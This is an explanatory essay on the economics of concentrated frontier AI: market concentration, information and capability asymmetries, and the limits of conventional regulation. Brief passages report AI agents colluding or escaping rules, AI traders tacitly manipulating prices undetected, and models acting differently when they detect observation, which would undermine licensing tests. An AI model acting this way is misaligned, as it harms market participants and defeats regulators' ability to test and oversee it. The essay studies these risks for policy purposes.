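# Concentrated frontier AI, information asymmetries and the limits of conventional regulation

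## What is the argument, and what economics does it rest on?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it. Frontier developers are the firms that train these models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some economists and lawyers worry that these firms could come to know and do things that their customers, rivals, investors and regulators cannot match or check, and that ordinary economic regulation would then become less effective. The worry draws on two old subjects in economics, monopoly and markets in which one side knows more than the other, and adds a newer concern about differences in analytical ability.

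Laid out in order, the argument has four links:

1. A few firms control the frontier models.
2. That control gives them information and capability that others lack.
3. They can use this lead to manipulate markets, which here means moving prices or people's choices by deception or artificial means.
4. Existing regulation works less well against them than it does against ordinary firms.

Each link in the argument can be true or false independently of the others. The information asymmetry does not require concentration, since twenty competing developers could each know far more about their own models than any customer does. A developer with an enormous lead might still earn more by selling access to its models than by exploiting anyone. Regulators can fail for reasons unrelated to AI, such as small budgets.

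The argument starts from market concentration, which is itself disputed. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra think the market for the most advanced models may become extremely concentrated, according to *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of their study. Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. A 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports that foundation models (the large general models on which other products build) have been a dynamic segment for three years, while hardware and data look structurally concentrated. If the market for models is not concentrated, the other steps in the argument could still hold, but they are weaker because customers who distrust one developer can go to another.

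### Where the argument comes from

The concentration link and part of the regulation link appear in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024). Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, lists eight challenges that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that performs intellectual tasks at or above the human level across domains) would pose for economic policy. The fifth is antitrust. Building AGI takes massive computing power, vast amounts of data and very specialised talent. These requirements keep newcomers out and favour large firms, so one firm or a small group could take the whole market and then extend its power into most other sectors. Korinek warns that traditional antitrust frameworks "may prove inadequate" because one firm could quickly come to dominate such a market and because AGI developers may integrate with large technology companies. Possible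 responses include mandatory data sharing, interoperability and new forms of oversight.

Korinek's fifth challenge is a worry about speed and market structure, and it does not depend on a firm knowing more than its regulator. It is also a forecast conditional on the arrival of AGI, which Korinek assumes in order to think through the consequences. Korinek adds that the challenges point in the right direction even if full AGI does not come soon.

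The information side of the argument draws on a draft research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. They ask what would follow if AI-driven economic power collected in a few companies or countries. They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central authority could gather the knowledge an economy runs on, because it is scattered among shopkeepers, carpenters and farmers, and much of it is never written down. Machine learning can extract some of this tacit knowledge, which weakens one old reason for leaving decisions dispersed. They take no position on whether the AI industry itself will become concentrated, since the steady gains from ever larger models favour concentration but falling costs and open-source models favour competition.

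The finished version of *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026. It lists nine "Grand Challenges", with decision-making power and information flows as separate items.

They stayed separate in the research that followed. The organisers of a September 2025 conference held by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of economists, asked contributors to assume that transformative AI exists and to reason from there. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes the resulting chapters. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton model concentration and find that a country importing AI from a monopolist can lose from both displaced workers and high prices. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh consider AI agents that collude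 or escape rules designed for human psychology. Peyman Shahidi and colleagues include manipulation among the risks of markets full of such agents. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig take up the Hayek question and ask when AI makes central decisions more efficient than dispersed ones. Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet model a decay of information, in which AI passes on knowledge so well that people lose the incentive to produce it.

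No single work appears to set out all four links as one argument about frontier developers. The nearest is Brunnermeier's *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for the central bankers' annual symposium at Jackson Hole. It contains something like each link: a few AI firms as choke points that extract undue rents, AI agents that read humans better than humans read them, trading systems that tacitly collude in price manipulation nobody can detect, and supervisors who must constrain agents "whose strategies they cannot read".

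But the actors and the order of the steps differ. Brunnermeier's asymmetry is between AI agents and humans, whoever built the agents, and concentration comes late in the argument, as a lasting result of society's dependence on AI. Brunnermeier mentions the developer-centred version only once, in passing, noting that the firms supplying the AI might be able to tilt financial products to their own ends without outsiders noticing. Brunnermeier calls the scenario speculative but worth preparing for, and thinks the advantages of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

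So the four-link argument combines separate strands of research. The concentration link comes from industrial economics, which also supplies models such as *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), on AI providers that disadvantage the downstream firms depending on them. The asymmetry link comes from the economics of information, the manipulation link draws on work on AI agents and finance, and the regulation link draws on models of rule-making under hidden information. *Artificial intelligence*, a literature review by Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin (2026) for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, covers market power and regulation under uncertainty in separate chapters with mostly different authors. Some works join two or three of the strands. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025), for instance, connects the power of a few AI operators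 to the weak bargaining position of the people who produce the information that AI uses. Combining strands doesn't make the argument wrong, but nobody has tested the connections between them, and evidence for one strand is not evidence for the next.

### Lost gains and mere transfers

A market failure here means a market outcome that wastes possible gains. Suppose an owner values a machine at $10,000 and a buyer values it at $15,000. A sale at any price in between creates $5,000 of gain. Suppose ordinary haggling would have ended at $12,500, but the seller works out exactly how badly the buyer needs the machine and holds out for $14,900. The higher price transfers $2,400 from the buyer to the seller, and the total gain is still $5,000. If the buyer instead suspects a trick and walks away, there is a market failure, because neither of them gets any of the $5,000.

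Market power usually transfers money from buyers to the seller and also destroys some of the gains from trade. Take a service that costs $2 to supply, with ten customers who value it at $10 and ten who value it at $5. Under strong competition the price is near $2 and all twenty buy, for a total gain of $110. A monopolist that must set one price does best at $10, which earns it $80 in profit, compared with $60 at a price of $5. The ten customers who still buy each pay $8 more than before, a transfer of $80. The other ten stop buying, and the $3 each would have gained is lost, for a total loss of $30.

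The distinction matters most for the manipulation link. A developer that forecasts prices better than other traders takes money from them, which by itself is only a transfer. Calling it a market failure requires showing some waste, such as traders giving up, money spent on defence, or prices that no longer guide investment well. Brunnermeier outlines one way this could happen, in which less sophisticated traders withdraw or move to venues that exclude AI, and the market becomes harder for everyone to trade in.

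Transfers can still do harm. The law forbids fraud whether or not it reduces total wealth, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that concentrated economic power often turns into political power. But the case for intervening against a transfer rests on fairness or power, so it needs different evidence.

### Akerlof's market for lemons

An information asymmetry exists when one party to a transaction or a rule knows relevant facts that the other does not. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), named after American slang for bad cars, gives the standard account of how this can wreck a market. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the paper probably the single most important contribution to the economics of information.

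This version follows a lecture by Autor (2004), in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, with smaller numbers. Each seller owns one item. Its quality is what it is worth to the seller, and is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. Buyers value each item at 1.5 times its quality, so an item of quality 60 is worth 90 to a buyer. Every item should therefore be sold, and if all were, the average gain would be 25 per item. But only the sellers know the quality of their items.

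Suppose the going price is p. An owner sells only if the item is worth p or less to them, so the items on offer range in quality from 0 to p, with an average of p/2. The average item is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, who would have to pay p for it.

At a price of 100, every item is on sale, the average quality is 50, and buyers will pay 75. At 75, the owners of everything better than 75 withdraw, the average drops to 37.5, and buyers will pay 56.25. At 56.25, more owners withdraw, and buyers will pay about 42. The same thing happens at every price above zero, so nothing trades, even though at every price some owners are willing to sell items that buyers would take if they could see the quality. Economists call this driving out of good products by bad ones adverse selection.

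Whether the market collapses completely depends on how much more buyers value the items than sellers do. If buyers valued them at more than twice the sellers' value, they would pay more than p at every price up to 100, and all the items would sell. Autor also works through a milder case with two types of used car. Good cars are worth $2,000 to buyers and $1,600 to their owners, while lemons are worth $1,000 and $800. If 40 percent of the cars are lemons, a car picked at random is worth exactly $1,600 to a buyer, and good cars still sell. If 50 percent are lemons, it is worth $1,500, so the owners of good cars keep them and only lemons trade. An information asymmetry can therefore leave a market intact, shrink it or destroy it, and which happens is an empirical question.

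In all of these cases, the waste goes beyond what cheated buyers lose. Akerlof insists that the cost of dishonesty also includes the honest business it drives out.

Now suppose owners can get a free certificate that states an item's true quality and that buyers believe. If only owners of items above 75 got one, the uncertified items would average 37.5 and be worth 56.25 to buyers. An owner with an item of quality 60 would refuse that price but could get up to 90 with a certificate, so would get one too. That lowers the average quality of the uncertified items, which leads the owner of the next-best item to certify, and this continues until only the owner of a worthless item has no reason to. Autor calls this the full-disclosure principle. No law has to require disclosure, because buyers infer that an item without a certificate is of low quality.

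Suppose a certificate costs 5 and the owner can sell a certified item at the buyer's full valuation, which is 1.5 times its quality. Certifying is worthwhile only if that price, minus the fee, is at least the item's quality, which requires a quality of 10 or more. The worst tenth of the items therefore stays unsold. Averaged over all items, the lost sales forfeit only 0.25 and the fees come to 4.5, so the market recovers 20.25 of the possible gain of 25.

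The certificate works because someone can measure quality, buyers can understand the result, and they trust the issuer. Each of these conditions can fail. Even when they all hold, certification can concentrate power because, as Akerlof noted in 1970, the institutions that solve the lemons problem tend to be large.

An AI developer may know how often its model fails while the customer does not. The asymmetry can also run the other way, as in insurance, where the customer normally knows more. Brunnermeier argues that AI firms erode the customer's advantage by learning from what their customers type, and calls the result inverse selection.

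### When both sides hold the same facts

A capability asymmetry exists when the parties may hold the same facts but one of them can analyse them, predict from them or act on them far better. A variation on Akerlof's market shows why this is a different problem. In this version, every seller hands over the item's complete sensor readings and repair history, but only the sellers own the software needed to turn those records into a quality figure. Buyers have all the facts but still cannot tell an item of quality 20 from one of quality 90, so they still offer 0.75p and the market still collapses.

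More disclosure would not help these buyers, but an independent appraiser with software as good as the sellers' would. So would the chance to rent such software from a supplier with no stake in the sale. Concentration matters for the asymmetry because, when there is only one supplier, a buyer can't take the records to another and may have to rely on the counterparty's own reading of them.

Brunnermeier uses the board game Go to make a related point. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Both players could see the whole board and knew the rules, yet professional commentators took the program's 37th move in the second game for a mistake and understood only later how strong it was. Brunnermeier calls the general condition "asymmetric understanding", in which one party can reliably anticipate how the other will respond, while the other's best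 picture of the first party is systematically wrong. This is narrower than capability asymmetry, which also covers a party that merely thinks faster or further ahead along lines that both could follow.

The usual remedies for hidden information depend on the recipient being able to interpret it. An auditor may have a complete record of an AI agent's calculations and still not know why the agent acted. If the auditor asks the agent for its reasons, the answer is another output of the same system and may not match what caused the decision.

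A newsletter simulation by Rinesi puts the regulator in the same position. The regulator vets simple games between a company and its customers and approves those that look safe for the customers. Unknown to the regulator and customers, the company can infer the hidden state of the world and predict how customers will behave, so the game it plays differs from the one the regulator approved. Rinesi built this advantage into a toy model, so the simulation is not evidence that any firm has one.

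Disclosure can still help with a capability gap. Once commentators had worked through the logic of AlphaGo's move, the gap on that point closed. A regulator with strong AI of its own can read far more than human examiners could. Society also does not always need to understand how something works. Companies sold aspirin from 1899, and scientists explained its mechanism only in 1971, but researchers could test its effects in the meantime because a pill does not change its behaviour in response to the people studying it. Brunnermeier worries that AI agents might. In deliberately constructed tests, some models have behaved differently when they had cues that someone was watching.

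### What conventional regulation assumes

Conventional regulation means the competition law, disclosure duties, consumer protection, market-conduct rules, licensing and liability that predate AI-specific law. Several of these serve, among other purposes, to address the lemons problem; Autor lists licensing, mandated information and legal liability as responses to it. Each relies on an official or a court being able to see certain things.

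| Tool | What it does | What the regulator or court must be able to observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition law | Stops cartels, harmful mergers and abuse of a dominant position | Who competes with whom, what terms rivals get and, for a cartel, usually some trace of an agreement |
| Disclosure duties | Make firms reveal facts that buyers or investors need | Which facts matter and whether the firm's account of them is true |
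| Consumer protection | Forbids misleading or unfair treatment of customers | What the customer saw or heard, and whether it would mislead a typical person |
| Market-conduct rules | Ban insider dealing and manipulation in financial markets | The orders and trades, who was behind them and often what that person knew or intended |
| Licensing | Admits only approved firms or products | Quality before entry, in a test that predicts behaviour afterwards |
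| Liability | Makes a firm pay for harm it has caused | The harm, its cause and often how much care the firm took |

Some of these assumptions concern facts, such as who owns a trading account, that a regulator with the power to demand documents can often establish. Others require judgement as well as access. Disclosure duties work only if the recipients can use what they receive, as the altered lemons market showed. Licensing depends on conduct during the test being representative of later conduct, and a model that recognises tests would undermine that. Rules against cartels and manipulation rely on communications and intent, and Brunnermeier points out that collusion among AI traders may involve neither, so the law might have to attach liability to outcomes.

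Korinek's objection to antitrust is instead that a competition authority may see clearly what is happening in a market and still act too late, because the market has already tipped.

Liability requires the least knowledge in advance, because courts act after harm has occurred. But it needs a defendant who can pay. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when the damage it could do exceeds what anyone could collect from it, and such a firm has too little reason to be careful. The traditional remedy is compulsory insurance, because an insurer that would have to pay for the damage will monitor the firm and charge more for recklessness. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that this should work for smaller frontier AI firms, but expects little improvement for the major developers because they already have enormous assets to lose.

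## How concentrated is frontier AI, and will it stay that way?

The claim that a few firms control frontier AI can refer to concentration of sales, capability or computing power. A few firms may receive most of what customers spend on AI, only a few may be able to build the best models, or a few may make the chips and own the data centres that every developer needs. These three kinds of concentration have moved in different directions since 2023.

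Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four equal firms score 2,500, and a hundred equal firms score 100.

### Sales, capability and computing power

At the end of 2023, OpenAI led on both sales and capability. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), the study behind the forecast of extreme concentration, reports that ChatGPT took 39 percent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 percent and Google 7 percent. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,470. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two companies as one supplier raises the index to at least 4,810.

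Capability then spread quickly. By November 2024, sixteen developers had a model that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers to the same request. OpenAI was still first, but its best model had only a 55 percent chance of beating Google's and a 58 percent chance of beating Anthropic's, which ranked fourth. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI still kept a large lead in users and revenue.

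Developers have continued to enter the market since then. The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period. The brief also finds that eight developers have a model that offers the most quality at its price, compared with two developers three years earlier. A cheap and mediocre model qualifies if nothing equally good costs less, so some of these eight developers may not be among the top firms.

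At the very top there are three or four. Goldstein and Salib name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and perhaps xAI, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions. They are close together. At the end of May 2026, on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, while the best models from Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 157. On December 3 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

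The leading model also changes more often than it used to. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) show in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each led for about a year, but later leaders have lasted only months. They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace through which app developers reach hundreds of models, and checked many of the results against data from Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of usage on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The ten models used most at the end of 2025 had held 20 percent of the market four months before that date, and none of them had existed ten months before it.

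Start-ups and programming are overrepresented on OpenRouter, so these shares are a poor guide to the consumer market, where ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in early 2026. One report that Goldstein and Salib cite put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $25 billion in March 2026, with Anthropic narrowing the gap. Sales therefore look less concentrated than in 2023, but the OECD notes that data on market shares are hard to obtain, so nobody can calculate a reliable concentration index.

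Computing power is the most concentrated of the three. According to the OECD, Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for the graphics chips that train and run AI in 2023. That share alone gives a concentration index of 8,100. Three firms had 74 percent of cloud computing, which gives an index of at least 1,825. Google's own chips now compete with Nvidia's, so Nvidia's share may have fallen. The five largest American technology firms invested $400 billion in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Even so, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

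Concentration in chips does not automatically produce concentration in models. If Nvidia raises its prices across the board, every developer pays more. The worry is greater when a supplier of computing power also builds models, as Google, Amazon and Microsoft do, because it could favour its own models.

### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters. If such models trail the frontier closely, even a lone frontier developer has limited power over price. The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's score and look back to the first day that a publicly available closed model matched it.

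Raschka calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates based on Epoch's own measures, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate from a British government institute.

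| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| British institute, via Semafor | August 2026 | Hacking and cyber defence | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking and cyber defence | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability, best open-weight model | 3 months |
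| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability, best American open-weight model | 6 months |

A lag in months does not show how much better the leader is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that in June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model 3.4 months old. The best closed model by then scored 60. Epoch AI's figure of four months corresponds to 8 points on its own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These comparisons leave out unreleased models, and open-weight models may look closer than they are if their developers tune them to well-known tests.

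Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the open-weight lag is largely a Chinese lag too. By Raschka's figures, the lag is about twice as long for a buyer that rules out Chinese models. Gul argues that China's strength is in having dozens of capable developers that take turns near the front, so the failure of any one matters little. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, is more pessimistic and forecasts a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs, which lets a follower learn from the leader cheaply.

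### How many firms can the market support?

Korinek and Vipra do not dispute that competition is fierce, but their forecast rests mainly on costs. Training a frontier model is a fixed cost, the same however many customers the developer gets, while each answer costs little to produce. One model can also serve many industries. They cite estimates that spending on computing for frontier models had grown by a factor of about 3.1 a year for 15 years. The faster this spending grows, the fewer developers a market of a given size can support.

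A standard model of entry makes this precise. Suppose n identical firms sell the same service. Each unit costs c to supply, and the price falls as total output Q rises, so that P = a − bQ. Each firm decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' output as given, which economists call Cournot competition. Each then sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) and earns S/(n + 1)² before fixed costs, where S = (a − c)²/b is the size of the market. Every firm must also pay a fixed cost F. Firms keep entering as long as they can cover it, so entry stops around the point where

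(n + 1)² = S/F.

If S is 400 and F is 16, then S/F is 25 and four firms survive, each earning exactly enough to cover its fixed cost. If F rises to 64, S/F is 6.25 and n is 1.5, so there is room for only one firm. That firm earns 100, well above its fixed cost, but no second firm enters, because each would then earn about 44 and lose money. The gap between price and unit cost rises from a fifth of (a − c) to a half. If the market also quadruples, to 1,600, S/F is 25 again and four firms remain.

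High training costs do not produce a monopoly if the market grows as fast as they do. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will grow faster. They put the entire generative AI market at $3 billion in 2023, and Goldstein and Salib cite expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion for OpenAI alone, which is more than four times as much. Training costs growing by a factor of 3.1 a year would have risen more than ninefold over those two years. But the 2025 figure leaves out every other developer, so the comparison doesn't show that costs are growing faster than the market.

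The model also assumes milder competition than small firms may face. If firms sell identical products and undercut each other, two are enough to push the price down to unit cost. Neither can then recover F, so only one can survive. Korinek and Vipra thought the price war of 2024 came close to this. Fierce competition may therefore lead to concentration, as it did for the digital platforms of the early 2000s, when years of losses drove out most firms and left one or a few dominant in each market.

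### Scarce inputs, data and habit

Frontier developers have already secured scarce inputs, which in Korinek and Vipra's account could also protect whoever is ahead. Besides chips, these inputs include data and skilled people. Data has become harder to collect, and one study Korinek and Vipra cite found that 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawlers. Researchers want to work where there is plenty of computing power and other good researchers, so a newcomer has to pay a premium to hire them away.

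Users also generate data that can improve the model, and a better model attracts more users. Search engines improved in a similar way, but Korinek and Vipra do not think this data feedback is the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that data feedback can favour the firm that is behind if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough.

To see why the speed matters, suppose each doubling of a firm's data adds one point of quality, and the leader has 100 million records while the follower has 10 million. Another 10 million records each would raise the follower's quality by one point and the leader's by only 0.14. But the leader has more users and probably collects more data. If both firms' data grow by 10 percent a month, the quality gap stays the same. The follower would then catch up only if returns fell faster than in this example, for instance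 because quality approaches a ceiling.

The last of these forces is user inertia, and there is good evidence for it. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 percent to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent over 90 percent of their usage to a single model. Open-weight models had under 30 percent of usage even though they cost about 90 percent less than closed models of similar measured intelligence. Some of this preference for closed models must reflect real differences that benchmarks miss, but it still means that a rival can match a leading model's scores at a far lower price without winning most of the market.

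### The case against natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is one. They focus on the market for general-purpose models and set aside chips and cloud computing.

Goldstein and Salib's main argument is fast following, in which competitors soon match a leading model for much less money. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $125 million in two years. Capability also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer willing to accept a slightly worse model can spend far less. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it. Goldstein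 and Salib compare this to a world where the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months, so that the first railway would not have kept its monopoly for long.

They add that training costs are small relative to the market. They use a speculative figure of $1 billion for training GPT-5 and put the cost of running ChatGPT at about $5 billion, compared with OpenAI's expected revenue of $13 billion. They think user data matters less than it used to because developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires good problems and test environments, which engineers can build without a large user base. Finally, customers have different tastes. Someone may prefer Claude for code and ChatGPT for mathematics, and pay for both.

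History so far supports their view. In 2017 Google had the money, the data centres and the invention behind modern language models, yet two start-ups later overtook it. Goldstein and Salib even suggest that today's concentration may be close to ideal, because temporary profits at the frontier reward innovation and followers soon compete them away.

However, falling costs alone save a close follower less than DeepSeek's example suggests. If costs halve every eight months, a developer six months behind saves only about 40 percent. DeepSeek's saving was much larger, but that was relative to a model more than a year and a half old. To save more, a developer six months behind has to accept a somewhat worse model or rely on published research or distillation, both of which leading developers can restrict.

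Their comparison of training costs with revenue has a similar gap. By their figures, OpenAI would have had about $7 billion left over in 2025. Yet they acknowledge that frontier companies run at a significant loss, which they attribute mostly to research, development and growth. Research that a firm must do to stay at the frontier is part of the fixed cost F. Korinek and Vipra also point out that published training costs usually cover only the final run. F is therefore much larger than $1 billion, though it is unclear how much of the spending is unavoidable.

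The pattern of entry fits both views. In the data from Demirer and colleagues, the number of creators of open-weight models had risen steeply to 75 by December 2025, while the number of creators of closed models had been 10 since April. So developers can easily enter the market behind the frontier, but not at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib are probably right that no developer can charge monopoly prices for last year's capabilities. For the newest capabilities, the outcome depends on whether a leader can use its lead to gain a larger one.

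### The intelligence feedback loop

Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" that could make frontier AI more concentrated and that older digital markets did not have. A developer uses its best unreleased model to write code and do research for the next one. A better model speeds up this work, so the leader may pull further and further ahead. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help, which the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and one firm ends up with a large monopoly. Korinek and Vipra add that the loop depends on further progress not becoming difficult too fast.

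Suppose a developer takes 12 months to build its next generation of model, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. Later generations then take 8, 5.3, 3.6 and 2.4 months. If an equally able rival follows the same path three months behind, the lag stays at three months but grows from a quarter of a generation to more than a whole one. If each generation also needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, every generation takes 12 months and the lead stays at a quarter of a generation.

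The example assumes that the rival gets no help from the leader's models. If the leader sells its newest model immediately, the rival can also use it for research and may catch up. If the leader withholds it, the model speeds up only the leader's research.

Korinek and Vipra's evidence was that AI produced more than 25 percent of new code at Google in 2024. The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If programming took half of a researcher's time, and AI wrote a quarter of the code instantly and without errors, the researcher would save an eighth of their time and work about 1.14 times as fast. Experiments would still need computing time, and someone would still have to decide which ones to run. By 2026 the OECD was listing self-improving AI among the market features that could make leadership durable, but it presented this as a risk and did not estimate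 its size.

A strong loop should make leaders pull away, so the 2026 data on lags and leaders provide an indirect test. Epoch AI's measured lag for open-weight models grew from about three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, a small increase consistent with a strong loop. Raschka finds no steady trend. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo in late 2026. As the example showed, the gap in capability can widen even when the lag in months is steady, so these figures cannot rule the loop out.

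Turnover at the top is more informative, because a strong loop should keep the same firm in front. The lead plainly changed hands through 2025, but the picture for 2026 is less clear. In Raschka's comparison, Anthropic models were the first to reach the scores of both Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, in June and at the start of September, and an Anthropic model was ahead again in December. Rivals may have led in between, and half a year is a short time. If a loop benefited several leading developers about equally, the lead would also change hands among them while everyone else fell behind.

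### How much is a lead of a few months worth?

Most customers have little need for the most capable models. Demirer and colleagues ranked usage by the measured intelligence of the model used, and found that even the 90th percentile fell well below the best model available. If a frontier developer raises its prices, a firm that needs translation or routine customer service can switch to another provider and lose little. The developer has market power only in work that only the newest models do well, such as hard programming, and the range of such work changes every few months as followers catch up.

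The rest of the argument requires less concentration than a monopoly, and for some purposes a short lead is enough. How long a lead must last depends on how long the advantage takes to use compared with how long others take to respond. A developer that wanted to lock in customers for years would need to stay ahead for a good part of that time, while one that could forecast a price better than other traders might need only days. In hacking, a lag of six or seven months leaves plenty of time to find and exploit a weakness that defenders with older models cannot see.

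The step from one frontier firm to two matters much more than the step from four to eight, because with two, a customer or regulator can use one developer's model to check the other's claims. The three or four close rivals of late 2026 make such checks possible, as long as they sell access to their best models and do not share an interest in keeping quiet. Frequent changes of leader help less than they seem to. If the lead passes to a different firm every four months, outsiders are still always four months behind some firm, but a competition authority that takes years to prove dominance may never have a case, because no firm is dominant for long.

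## What do frontier developers know and have that others do not?

Measurements of how far other models lag behind the leading ones leave out models the leaders have not released. A frontier developer may have a stronger model than any it sells, and may have used it to discover things that nobody else knows. It also knows how it built its products and how they fail in its own tests, and it can see much of what customers do with them. Some of these advantages are information asymmetries and others are capability asymmetries. Several resemble the secrets that manufacturers, banks and laboratories keep.

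### Models that outsiders cannot use

An internal model is one that a developer uses but has not released. Every developer has one for at least a short time, because it has to test a finished model before selling it. This delay puts followers further behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles roughly every 5.5 months, so the leaders can do tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If a leader also has an internal model three months ahead of anything on sale, its lead over open-weight models is about 7.4 months, and it can do tasks about 2.5 times as long.

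The best documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 but withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, said the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" in software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). It could also write programs that exploit such vulnerabilities. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own software first, and offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

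Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, mostly tests of writing exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. If the trend had held, a model this good at exploits would have arrived around November.

The gain in finding vulnerabilities is much less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by twenty-one large organisations was 142 percent above their 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But they also spent much more on the search, which would probably have raised the count even with an older model. When the model examined curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Anthropic therefore had a real lead in exploits but perhaps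 only a small one in finding vulnerabilities.

Outsiders had trouble establishing how capable Mythos Preview was. Some sceptics argued that it was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, relying partly on scores from an early version. That version was close to GPT-5.5, but the organisations in Project Glasswing had a much stronger one. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from previous frontier models, so at least one government could check part of Anthropic's account.

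The public got a model of the same class nine weeks after the announcement, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Google's lead with Gemini 4 Carbon was shorter. Artificial Analysis ranked it first in October 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, when only selected users had access. About two weeks later, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had passed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

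Other internal models may never be released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that Anthropic staff were using "heavily" in August for coding, generating data and multi-step work that the model does on its own. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than Mythos brought, and had no plans to release the model. It told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions like this as a normal part of research.

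By late November, the gap between unreleased and public models seems to have been large. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described the two companies' unreleased models as far more powerful than their public ones. These sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is imprecise, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. The proof is strong evidence of a gap in mathematics, but weaker evidence of one in areas such as forecasting or sales.

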